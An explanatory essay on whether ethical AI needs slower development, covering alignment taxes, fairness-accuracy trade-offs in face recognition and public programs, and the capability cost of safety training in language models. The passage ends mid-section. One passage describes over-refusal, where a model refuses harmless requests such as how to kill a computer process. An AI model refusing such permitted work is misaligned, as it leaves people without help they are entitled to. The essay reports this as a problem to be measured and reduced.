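# Does ethical AI require slower development, or do ethics and capability go together?

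## What do the two claims say, and do they contradict each other?

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, grant loans, set priorities for medical care and write software. People who want these systems to be ethical disagree about what that requires. Some hold that AI can become ethical only if its development slows, because companies racing each other do not leave enough time for testing, consultation and safety research. Others hold that ethics and capability support each other. They argue that a biased or untrusted system works badly, loses customers and invites regulation, so a company that wants a good product already has reason to build an ethical one. The dispute covers everyday harms, such as a hiring tool that marks down women, and the danger that people lose control of far more advanced systems.

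Capability here means how well an AI system performs tasks. Developers usually measure it with standard tests called benchmarks. Ethics work means work that makes a system fairer, safer, more honest or more accountable, including safety research, testing and audits. Many companies call it "responsible AI".

Jonathan Rotner (2020) made both claims in *How Can Ethics Make Better AI Products*, written for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. He wrote that "decisions to act quickly or to act responsibly live in tension", and a few lines later that "ethical AI products are better AI products". He argued that companies want to be first to market and US security officials fear losing an arms race to China, so both put systems into use before anyone has evaluated them properly.

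Rotner's example of a hospital algorithm supports both claims. Data scientists trained the algorithm on past spending. Less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients with the same level of need, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients and gave them less access to care. Rotner thought doctors, nurses and patients could have prevented this with a vote in the design from early on. Involving them would have produced a better product, and it would also have taken time. But his essay offers cases of harm and no measurements, and he presents the link between ethics and quality as something advocates still have to demonstrate.

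### How developers build a model, and what "slowing" means

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers make a general-purpose AI system. They first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections, called weights, when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then build the model into a product, release it, monitor its performance and update it. Developers can do ethics work at any of these stages. For example, they can filter harmful material out of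 the data, test the model for dangerous abilities, or add software that blocks harmful requests.

"Slowing" can mean three things. A company can delay releasing a finished model while staff test it. It can advance capability more slowly, for example by delaying training of its next model. People call this pacing when the aim is to let safety work keep up. Or it can stop advancing capability, as the signers of a 2023 open letter asked laboratories to do for six months with their most powerful models.

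Delaying a release, slowing progress and halting development have different effects. A later release protects the public from an untested product, but the company can keep building the next model in the meantime, and its staff may already be using the unreleased one. Slower progress gives researchers more time between generations of models. A halt also gives them time, but somebody has to decide when it ends.

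All three came up in a single announcement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, during the 2026 debate over pacing. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had paused model launches, which is later release. It had also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and it planned to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in capability research. Both of those steps slow the advance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a halt as "infeasible and undesirable". These labels are easily confused. Amodei called the six weeks a delay, while StanislavKrym (2026) shared the same passage on a forum as news of a pause, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

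Other writers define slowing differently. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, includes a lower overall speed, a halt to whole categories of work until researchers are confident that work is safe, and a shift of people and money from riskier projects to others. Such a shift could leave the total pace of AI research unchanged, so a person can consistently want dangerous systems to arrive later and medical ones sooner.

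It is also unclear how much slowing AI development differs from pausing it in practice. A 2026 forum post, *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, proposes that as much progress as was made in 2025 should take five to ten years, partly because nobody would have to pick the right moment to stop or restart. One reader replied that the right rate is just as hard to pick, and that governments could enforce a pause more easily.

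### Four claims inside "ethics and capability go together"

People who say that ethics and capability go together may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

One claim is that a system that is wrong about some people is, by definition, a worse system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a version of this claim in a passage reprinted in *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?* He observes that civil engineers have no separate name for building bridges that stay up, and says AI researchers should think about their own work in the same way. No experiment could refute this claim, because it depends on what "better" means. For the same reason, it doesn't establish how long the work takes, and Russell calls the problem difficult and unsolved.

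The definition also needs a standard of what counts as wrong. Rotner imagines a bank with loan applications from 200 men and 150 women. It could approve 100 men and 100 women, or half of each group, which is 100 men and 75 women. People have called both approaches fair, but a single algorithm cannot follow both.

The technical claim is that ethics work improves performance on tasks. Experiments can test this one. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, gives a supporting example from OpenAI, where he led work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 further on human feedback to produce InstructGPT. Human evaluators on average preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

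The commercial claim is that trust wins customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) draw it from the economics of product safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Buyers who prefer safe products, and can tell which ones are safe, will pay more for them, and a company that sells unsafe ones loses its reputation. However, Askell and her coauthors doubt that buyers of AI usually have the information this requires. Amodei (2026) describes a related effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: when several job candidates tell a company that they turned it down because Anthropic had some responsible practice, the company becomes much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and has sometimes seen it with customers too. He also argues in the essay that the industry must slow down enough to get through the present period safely, so he too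 holds both claims.

The regulatory claim is that failures lead to rules that cost companies more than prevention would have. Askell and colleagues mention "burdensome regulation" and lawsuits among the consequences of releasing unsafe products. The claim could be wrong if governments don't react to a failure, or if the rules they write are cheap to follow. Rotner instead sees regulation as part of what makes ethics profitable. He expects it to raise costs at first and then to help the most innovative companies, because a national standard would let them attract customers who want ethical products.

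The commercial claim can be true even if the technical one is false. If a company lost customers over a privacy scandal while its model scored as well as before, that would support only the commercial claim.

### Complements, trade-offs and who benefits

Two things are complements when more of one raises the value of the other. They are independent when more of one makes no difference to the other. They trade off when getting more of one means giving up some of the other. Saying that two things are complements is therefore a stronger claim than saying that they don't conflict.

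Two goals can complement each other and still compete for resources. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022), Scott Alexander grants that building AI and aligning it could be complementary, like building airplanes and keeping them from crashing. He then describes the view of many people in AI safety that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system, and that the best chance is to delay such systems until somebody does. The airplane comparison does not answer that argument, because keeping a plane from crashing makes it a better plane but may still take its designers another year.

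The relation can also change with the amount of ethics work. Early work on a model may remove plain errors and make it more useful, while later restrictions may block things that customers legitimately want. Leike's example of such restrictions is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safety limits that interfered with some legitimate uses. Two competitors with fewer limits, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, were adopted more widely. He warns that the products also differed in other ways, so the limits may not explain the gap. Still, two researchers could report opposite results and both be right if one studied the first month of ethics work on a product and the other studied the tenth.

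The plausibility of the commercial claim also depends on who benefits. The claim is most plausible for user-facing quality, which covers the ethical properties that help the buyer or user directly. Rotner mentions webcams that could not track darker-skinned faces. Their owners would notice the fault, and the maker could expect complaints and returns. Third-party protection covers properties that mainly help other people. Askell and colleagues point to software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. A court buys the tool, but any bias in it affects defendants, who have no say in the purchase. For third-party protection, the commercial claim needs an added incentive, such as a lawsuit, a regulation or a buyer who cares about the people affected. Some properties belong to both categories. Reliable car brakes, for example, protect the people in the car and the pedestrians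 in front of it.

### Three alignment taxes, and why both claims can be true

An alignment tax is any disadvantage of building an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, asks whether this tax could be negative, meaning that the aligned system would be better or cheaper. The technical claim is, in effect, that the tax can be negative for performance, but performance is only one of the three kinds of alignment tax that Leike distinguishes.

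The performance tax is what a model loses on some task through alignment. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing power that the aligned model needs to get back to the old score. If the model has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it has to write four answers on one task in ten, average computing per task rises from 1 to 1.3, a tax of 30 percent. (Leike's post gives 40, which counts the first answer as an extra.)

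The development tax consists of researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost.

The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, his team could do it in three, because they could reuse code and data. He did not expect that to last, because he thought the old methods would stop working once models did work that people struggle to check, and developers would need new ones. If alignment research cannot keep up, he wrote, "we'd have to slow down or pause AI progress", which he thought would be very hard to coordinate.

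Both claims can be true of the same product, as they were for InstructGPT. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to unaligned models of similar size, so for them the performance tax was negative. InstructGPT also took nine months. The claim that ethics makes better products is usually about the performance tax, while the claim that ethics needs time is about the time-to-deployment tax. The two contradict each other only if someone adds a premise, for instance that the rewards of ethics work are large enough to make companies do all the ethics work needed without slowing down.

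An invented example shows how that premise can be false. A company is building software that transcribes doctors' conversations with patients. It divides its months between capability work (C) and ethics work (E), which here means fixing errors on accents the first version handled badly. Suppose the product's value is C × E, so the two are complements, and the software needs six months of ethics work before it serves all patients acceptably.

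With twelve months until release, the company gets the most valuable product, worth 36, by spending six months on ethics and six on capability, and the software is acceptable. If a rival's plans force a release after eight months, the most valuable split is four and four, worth 16, and the software is two months short of the ethics work it needs. The company could still spend six months on ethics, but that would leave two for capability and a product worth 12. So a company that wants the most valuable product builds acceptable software when it has twelve months but not when it has eight, even though ethics work makes the product more valuable in both cases. The word "only" in "only if development slows" is still too strong, since the company could also hire more people or settle for less capability.

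Now suppose that the ethics work protects people who are not customers, such as relatives whose details patients mention and the software might leak. If buyers do not care about this, the product's value to them depends on C alone. The most profitable amount of ethics work is then zero, whether the company has eight months or twelve. A later release date would not lead to more ethics work unless something else obliged the company to use the time for it.

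## Do biased systems perform worse, and does removing bias cost accuracy?

Bias is a good test of the claim that ethics work improves performance, because researchers can count a system's errors and compare them between groups of people. In several well-known cases, the biased system made more errors on one group, and companies that reduced the bias got more accurate products. In other cases, a developer has to give up some accuracy to treat groups equally. The outcome depends largely on where the bias comes from and how people measure accuracy.

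### Cases where the bias was an error

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photo whether a person is a man or a woman. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that darker- and lighter-skinned women and men all appeared in large numbers. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates, in percent, were:

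| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the portraits and accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the errors. If Microsoft's program had been as accurate on darker-skinned women as on lighter-skinned women, its overall error rate would have fallen from 6.3 to about 2.3 percent. Poor photos from some parliaments could have explained part of the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent. All of the Microsoft program's errors on those portraits were on darker-skinned women.

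The benchmarks of the time made such a fault easy to miss. In one released by the US government, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women, while 59.4 percent were lighter-skinned men. With that mix, Microsoft's error rates for the four groups would average about 2.2 percent, a little over a third of the program's error rate on the balanced set.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 17.0 percent for IBM. Overall error rates had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the systems had become both fairer and more accurate. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent on darker-skinned women.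 These higher rates suggest that public criticism prompted the other companies to improve, although two companies make a small comparison group.

The hospital algorithm in Rotner's essay had a different fault. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) found that it predicted the cost of care well, but that cost was a poor guide to how much help Black patients needed. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) calls this label bias, because the labels, the recorded answers that a model learns to predict, were the wrong ones. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that closing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A developer who checked only the cost predictions would have thought the algorithm worked well, even though it often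 passed over sicker patients.

### Face recognition today

These cases are now old, and guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying the person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Grother (2026), who runs the tests, describes broad and lasting gains in accuracy in *Face Recognition*, a talk he gave in June. As an example, he put his 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They found him from photos taken in other years, including one with his face in shadow and one with his head turned far to the side.

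The remaining errors are uneven across demographic groups. An algorithm can fail to match two photos of the same person (a false negative) or match photos of two different people (a false positive). According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, false positive rates vary much more between groups than false negative rates do. False positives are generally more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young. One algorithm falsely matched different Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about one of every 16,000 comparisons, and different Nigerian women over 65 in about one of every 72.

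Algorithms also differ greatly in how uneven their error rates are. After adjusting for how many people of each group were in the database, NIST found that one algorithm wrongly matched West African women about 4 times as often as Eastern European women, and another did so about 60 times as often. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives a lack of some groups in the training data as a possible cause. Consistent with this, Grother observed that some Chinese algorithms rarely confuse Chinese faces.

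If better training data fixes the problem, fairness and accuracy should tend to improve together, and there is some evidence that they do. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and reported that, in searches of a database, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (Biometric Update, May 2026) describes a similar pattern in software that estimates age, with average errors and differences between groups both falling in the newest algorithms. Neither result proves that work on fairness caused the gain in accuracy, because skilled developers with plenty of data may do well on both.

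Organizations that use face recognition have fewer options than the company that develops it. They can raise the threshold, which is how similar two photos must be before the system reports a match. That reduces false positives for every group but makes the system miss more true matches. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives, and Grother advises buyers to avoid algorithms with large differences between groups. So a police department with a biased algorithm faces a trade-off that its supplier might have avoided with better training data.

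The department may also have little reason of its own to care about false positives, because a false positive on a watchlist mainly harms a bystander. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches, as of March 2026. Preventing those errors is what the previous section called third-party protection, even when the same improvement gives the police a better tool.

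### Why a fairness constraint cannot raise accuracy on the same data

In all these cases the developers could improve the system itself. A fairness constraint instead limits which decisions a model may make, for instance by requiring it to accept men and women at the same rate.

Suppose a developer has a set of records and one measure of accuracy, and picks the rule that scores highest out of all the rules the software could learn. The developer then adds a constraint. Some rules break it, so the developer now has to choose from a shorter list. Every rule on the shorter list was also on the longer one, so none of them can beat the rule that the developer picked at first. In symbols, if F is the set of all rules and G is the part of F that satisfies the constraint, then

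max accuracy in G ≤ max accuracy in F.

A fairness constraint leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged only if one of the most accurate rules already satisfies it. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* that accuracy can fall when an outcome is more common in one group than in another. A rule that must accept equal shares of both groups then has to depart from the most accurate acceptance rate for at least one of them. A model can even satisfy the constraint by accepting everyone, which makes it useless.

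This argument is sound, but it applies only when both sides of the comparison use the same records and the same measure. It also assumes that the developer found the best rule at the start. Developers often don't, and then a change they make for fairness can also improve accuracy.

### How a constraint can help when the records are wrong

The labels used to train a model can themselves contain discrimination. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 job applicants, of whom 50 are qualified. Past managers hired all the qualified applicants in group A but rejected 30 of the 50 in group B at random. A developer then trains a model on these decisions, using application forms that clearly show who is qualified.

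Managers rejected 60 percent of the 50 qualified applicants in group B, so rejection is the most likely decision for each of them, and the model rejects them all. It matches the managers' decisions in 180 of 200 cases, or 90 percent, but correctly predicts whether the applicant is qualified in only 150, or 75 percent.

The developer then requires the model to accept equal shares of both groups, and the best way to do that is to accept the 50 qualified people in each. The model is now right about everyone's qualifications, so its accuracy has risen by 25 points. But its agreement with the managers has fallen to 170 cases, or 85 percent, and someone who tested it only against their old decisions would report that the fairness requirement had lowered accuracy by five points.

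Favier and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wick and colleagues found this effect with artificial data. Wick's team built a fair data set and then distorted it with label bias and selection bias. Selection bias means that the people in the data do not represent the population. A model trained on the distorted data with a fairness method was more accurate on the original, fair data than a model trained without one.

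Favier and colleagues suspect selection bias in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The administration had trained its fraud model on data that relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more often than Dutch people who did the same thing.

However, a constraint does not repair every biased data set. It works in the job example because the managers rejected qualified people at random, so the model still rated the qualified applicants in group B above the unqualified ones. If the managers had instead rejected everyone from certain schools, the model might fill its quota for group B with unqualified applicants. Favier and colleagues similarly argue that raising the number of Black patients in the health algorithm's program isn't enough, because the right patients have to get in. Predicting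 health instead of cost is the more direct repair.

Artificial data come with the true answers, but a company usually has only its own records and cannot check how far they are from the truth. It therefore has to assume something about what a fair world would look like. A critic who thinks the groups really do differ will reject that assumption and see only the five-point loss.

### What equal treatment costs when places are limited

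Even where the records are correct, the loss of accuracy from a fairness constraint can be small. Many public programs cannot help everyone who needs help, so they use a model to decide whom to help first. Such a program can be judged by its precision, the share of selected people who are in need, and its recall, the share of people in need whom it selects.

A hypothetical program has 100 places and draws from two groups, A and B, each with 100 people in need. A model scores everyone, and the program takes everybody above a single threshold. It selects 70 people from A, 42 of them in need, and 30 from B, 18 of them in need. Someone in need in A is then more than twice as likely to get help as someone in need in B. The program can make these chances equal by setting a stricter threshold for A and a looser one for B.

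| | Selected from A (in need) | Selected from B (in need) | Precision | Recall in A | Recall in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 70 (42) | 30 (18) | 60% | 42% | 18% |
| A threshold for each group | 46 (29) | 54 (29) | 58% | 29% | 29% |

The program has moved 24 places from A to B. Of the 24 people in A who lost a place, 13 were in need, compared with 11 of the 24 people in B who gained one. The program therefore reaches 58 people in need instead of 60. In general, the loss is the number of places moved, multiplied by the difference between the share of people in need among those who lose a place and the share among those who gain one. Here that is 24 × (13/24 − 11/24) = 2.

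The difference in need is small because everyone who changes places has a score close to the threshold. The highest-scoring people in B who had been left out replace the lowest-scoring people selected from A, and the model's predictions were fairly uncertain for both sets of people.

The loss would be large if the model were poor at identifying need in group B. Suppose only one in ten of the people added from B were in need, while the share in need among those removed from A stayed the same as before. The program would then have to move about 37 places from A to B to equalize recall. It would reach about 22 people in need in each group, and precision would fall from 60 to 44 percent. The program would do better to collect more information about group B so that the model could identify who needed help.

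A different definition of fairness could also change the answer. With one threshold, 60 percent of the people selected from each group were in need, so precision was equal. With separate thresholds, it was 63 percent in group A and 54 percent in group B, so the adjustment made the program less fair if fairness means equal precision.

*A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) argues that no single measure of fairness suits every use. Its examples include COMPAS, software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica found that, among offenders who did not reoffend, African Americans were twice as likely as white people to have been labeled high-risk. Other researchers disputed that this made the software biased.

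### Three studies with different results

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested separate thresholds on four real problems. They measured fairness by recall because, in a program that offers help, the main harm is missing someone who needs it. For a punishment such as denying bail, they would worry more about false positives.

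In Johnson County, Kansas, the model picked 500 people for mental health outreach from those at risk of going to jail within a year. In San José, California, it chose which apartment buildings to inspect for safety violations. In El Salvador, it picked the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out. For the fourth problem, the model used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for donations, to pick 1,000 requests that might go unfunded.

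Rodolfa and colleagues set the thresholds on past data and then tested them on later data, as an agency would have to do in practice. Before the adjustment, recall differed widely between groups. It was 50 percent higher for white people than for others in the Kansas problem, and the gap reached 250 percent among the students. The adjustment greatly reduced these gaps. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems. In Kansas, one percentage point would be five people out of 500.

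The method was also quick, because the team could choose the best model without considering fairness and adjust the thresholds afterward. The results were practically the same as when they considered fairness from the start. For problems like these, fairness hardly requires slower development. But the method requires knowing which group each person belongs to. NIST notes that face recognition systems usually apply one threshold to everyone because they cannot adjust it for the person in the photo.

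*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers applied 17 methods of reducing bias to eight standard tasks, such as predicting income from 1994 census data or deciding who is a good credit risk. Some methods change the training data, some change how the model learns, and some change its decisions afterward. The researchers scored the results on 11 measures of performance and 4 of fairness.

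Methods for reducing bias significantly lowered performance in 53 percent of the scenarios studied (42 to 66 percent, depending on the performance measure). They significantly improved fairness in only 46 percent, and in 25 percent both fairness and performance got worse. No method was best in every scenario, and the most successful one beat the others in 30 percent.

In their 2026 benchmark, Tan and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call fairness without harm. A method passes only if it narrows the gap between groups without raising any group's error rate. This rules out methods that narrow the gap by making the model worse for the group it served best. They compared a dozen methods on seven image datasets, most of them photos of faces or skin conditions.

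Researchers who propose a new fairness method sometimes compare it with a poorly tuned model, which makes the new method look better than it is. Tan and colleagues first tuned the ordinary model they used for comparison, trying different training settings and picking the version that did best across both groups. Most of the specialized fairness methods then failed to beat it reliably.

One approach in this benchmark did improve fairness without losing accuracy. It was a form of data augmentation, in which developers train a model on altered copies of their images as well as the originals. Developers already use this technique to make models more accurate, and here it improved fairness more than most of the methods researchers had designed for that purpose.

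### Why the results differ

The studies asked different questions, as a comparison of their designs shows.

| | What the researchers changed | How they judged performance | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodolfa and colleagues | Thresholds for each group | Precision among a fixed number of people | No change above 1 point |
| Chen and colleagues | Training data, learning or decisions | 11 measures, each counted separately | Significant falls in 42 to 66% of scenarios |
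| Tan and colleagues | Training data, learning or decisions | Accuracy for every group, against a well-tuned model | Most methods no better than the tuned model |

Rodolfa and colleagues changed only the decisions about people near the threshold, as in the worked example. Many of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested change what the model learns, which can affect its predictions about everyone. One method deletes ambiguous records from the training data because they may contain bias. The model then has less to learn from, which can make it less accurate.

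The number of measures also matters. A bank that approves more loans will find more of the good borrowers, which raises its recall, but it will probably also accept more bad ones, which lowers its precision. With 11 measures, one such change can count as a gain on some and a loss on others. This trade-off can't happen in a program with a fixed number of places, because precision and recall then rise and fall together.

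The headline percentages from Chen and colleagues also measure how often performance fell, not how far. A statistically significant fall of half a point counts the same as a fall of ten. Rodolfa and colleagues reported the size of the change, so many small losses would fit both sets of results.

The two teams also measured fairness differently. Rodolfa and colleagues picked one measure to suit the program and adjusted the thresholds to equalize it. Chen and colleagues scored each method on all four of their measures, including ones it was not built to improve. This is probably partly why they found that fairness improved less than half the time.

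All three teams relied on recorded outcomes, which can also be biased. A jail booking, for example, depends on whom the police arrest as well as on what people do. The studies therefore give good evidence about how much fairness reduces accuracy when accuracy is measured against existing records, but they could not detect a hidden gain like the one in the job applicant example.

The differences affect how much time a team needs. An agency with a fixed number of places and reliable records can adjust its thresholds quickly. A company with a problem more like those Chen and colleagues studied has to try several methods on its own data, because no method works best everywhere. Developers with the wrong labels, as in the health algorithm, have the most to do, because they must work out what the model should have predicted and then find or collect records of it.

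## Does training a language model to be safe make it less capable?

The fairness methods in the previous section changed models that make one kind of prediction. A language model can write code, solve equations and summarize contracts, so training it to refuse dangerous requests might damage unrelated skills. Experiments on small open models show that this damage occurs and is sometimes severe. They also show that the loss depends heavily on the training method, and that better methods can remove much of it.

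### How developers train a model on preferences and refusals

A pretrained model continues text. If a user types a question, the model may add more questions instead of answering, because lists of questions are common on the internet. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn such models into assistants. First, people wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compared answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning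 from human feedback (RLHF).

If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean 50 percent, and a one-point lead for A means about 73 percent. Training the reward model adjusts its scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. Developers usually also penalize the language model for moving far from its starting behavior, since it could otherwise drift toward strange text that scores well.

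Developers can teach refusals with the same procedure and different data. *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that Anthropic's researchers collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, workers wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, then chose the less harmful of two answers. The researchers trained some models on the helpfulness data alone and others on both sets. Many later studies use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

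### Where capability can get lost

One danger is that safety training makes a model forget other skills. A model uses the same weights for many skills, so a change that makes refusals more likely can also make its arithmetic worse. If the safety data contain no arithmetic, nothing in the training corrects the damage. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats forgetting as one important cause of the alignment tax, alongside others such as poor data and badly chosen training settings.

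Safety training can also weaken a model's reasoning. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Safety training examples often come from people or another model, and may contain a different style of reasoning or hardly any. A model that learns to imitate them can lose reasoning patterns that helped it solve hard problems.

A third loss is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. For example, it might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process on a computer. Its knowledge is intact, but the programmer gets no use from it.

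### How researchers measure the loss

Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterward. A model that falls from 75 to 63 has a tax of 12 points, and a model whose score rises has a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same comparison to reasoning. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax to mean that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. This definition treats the loss as certain, although researchers are still trying to settle whether it occurs.

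The subtraction measures only the performance tax, not the researchers' time or the calendar time, which Leike counted separately. The result also depends on whether the "before" model is a pretrained model that only continues text or an assistant that developers have already trained to be helpful. Early studies mostly used pretrained models and recent ones use assistants, which probably explains much of the disagreement between them.

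### Early results on large models

In 2021, safety training seemed to take little capability away from large models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested simple ways to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, such as putting instructive text before the conversation. The benefits grew with model size, and the large models performed as well as before.

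OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported the InstructGPT result from the first section, in which people preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but OpenAI reduced those losses by mixing in some of the original pretraining task, a technique Sun and colleagues call replay.

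Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF improved performance on almost all their language tests, and that developers could combine it with specialized training in Python programming or summarization.

These results are good evidence that turning a raw model into an assistant makes it more useful. They are weaker evidence about the effect of safety training, because the training taught the models to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm.

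### Larger losses in reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (2025), by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, examined models trained first to reason and then to be safe. The reasoning training made the models less safe. The safety training repaired this but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning tests. Huang's team compared two sets of safety examples: DirectRefusal, in which the model refuses after a short fixed piece of reasoning, and SafeChain, which contains longer reasoning from another model. DirectRefusal made the models safer than SafeChain did, but it also lowered their accuracy more.

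In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how large such losses can be. They trained s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal and on two other sets of safety examples. They then had s1.1-7B put each example into its own words and repeated the training with the reworded examples. The figures below are percentages, averaged over four reasoning tests and three safety tests.

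| Safety examples | Reasoning accuracy | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, reworded | 42.3 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, reworded | 44.1 | 98.1 |

Training on the original DirectRefusal examples reduced the model's reasoning accuracy by about two-thirds. Its score on a test of competition-style math fell from 81.4 to 10.2 percent. Rewording the examples recovered about three-quarters of the average loss but lowered safety by three points.

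The models trained on R1-ACT and STAR-1 scored the same on safety, but one kept almost twice as much reasoning accuracy as the other, so the loss depends on more than how safe a model becomes. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. They suggest that the model could already identify harmful requests and that training mainly activated that ability. Training on thousands of examples in an unfamiliar style may therefore reduce capability more than safety requires. However, even the best version in the table lost nine points.

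### Three methods that reduce the loss

Instead of changing the examples, researchers can restrict how training changes the model. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, look for changes that leave the model's processing of general tasks as it was. A layer of a model multiplies incoming numbers by its weights. Call the weights W, and call the inputs that general tasks produce K. If training adds a change D for which D × K = 0, then

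(W + D) × K = W × K,

so the layer's output on those tasks stays the same. Suppose a layer has two inputs and the second is always zero during math and coding. Training can then change the second weight freely without affecting either skill, and if dangerous requests activate the second input, the change can still affect how the model responds to them.

In a real model, hardly any input is exactly zero, so Niu's team treated very weak inputs as zero. They estimated K from 1,000 examples of math, code and common sense. Using more examples protected general skills better but left less room for safety training.

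Sun and colleagues restrict each training step instead. Their algorithm first calculates the direction in which changing the weights would improve safety fastest. It makes similar calculations for general skills, using as few as 100 to 200 examples for each, and removes the part of the safety step that lies along those directions. If the safety step is (3, 4) and a skill depends only on movement along the first axis, the model takes the step (0, 4). The step shrinks from length 5 to 4, so the model makes somewhat less progress on safety, but the step doesn't affect the skill.

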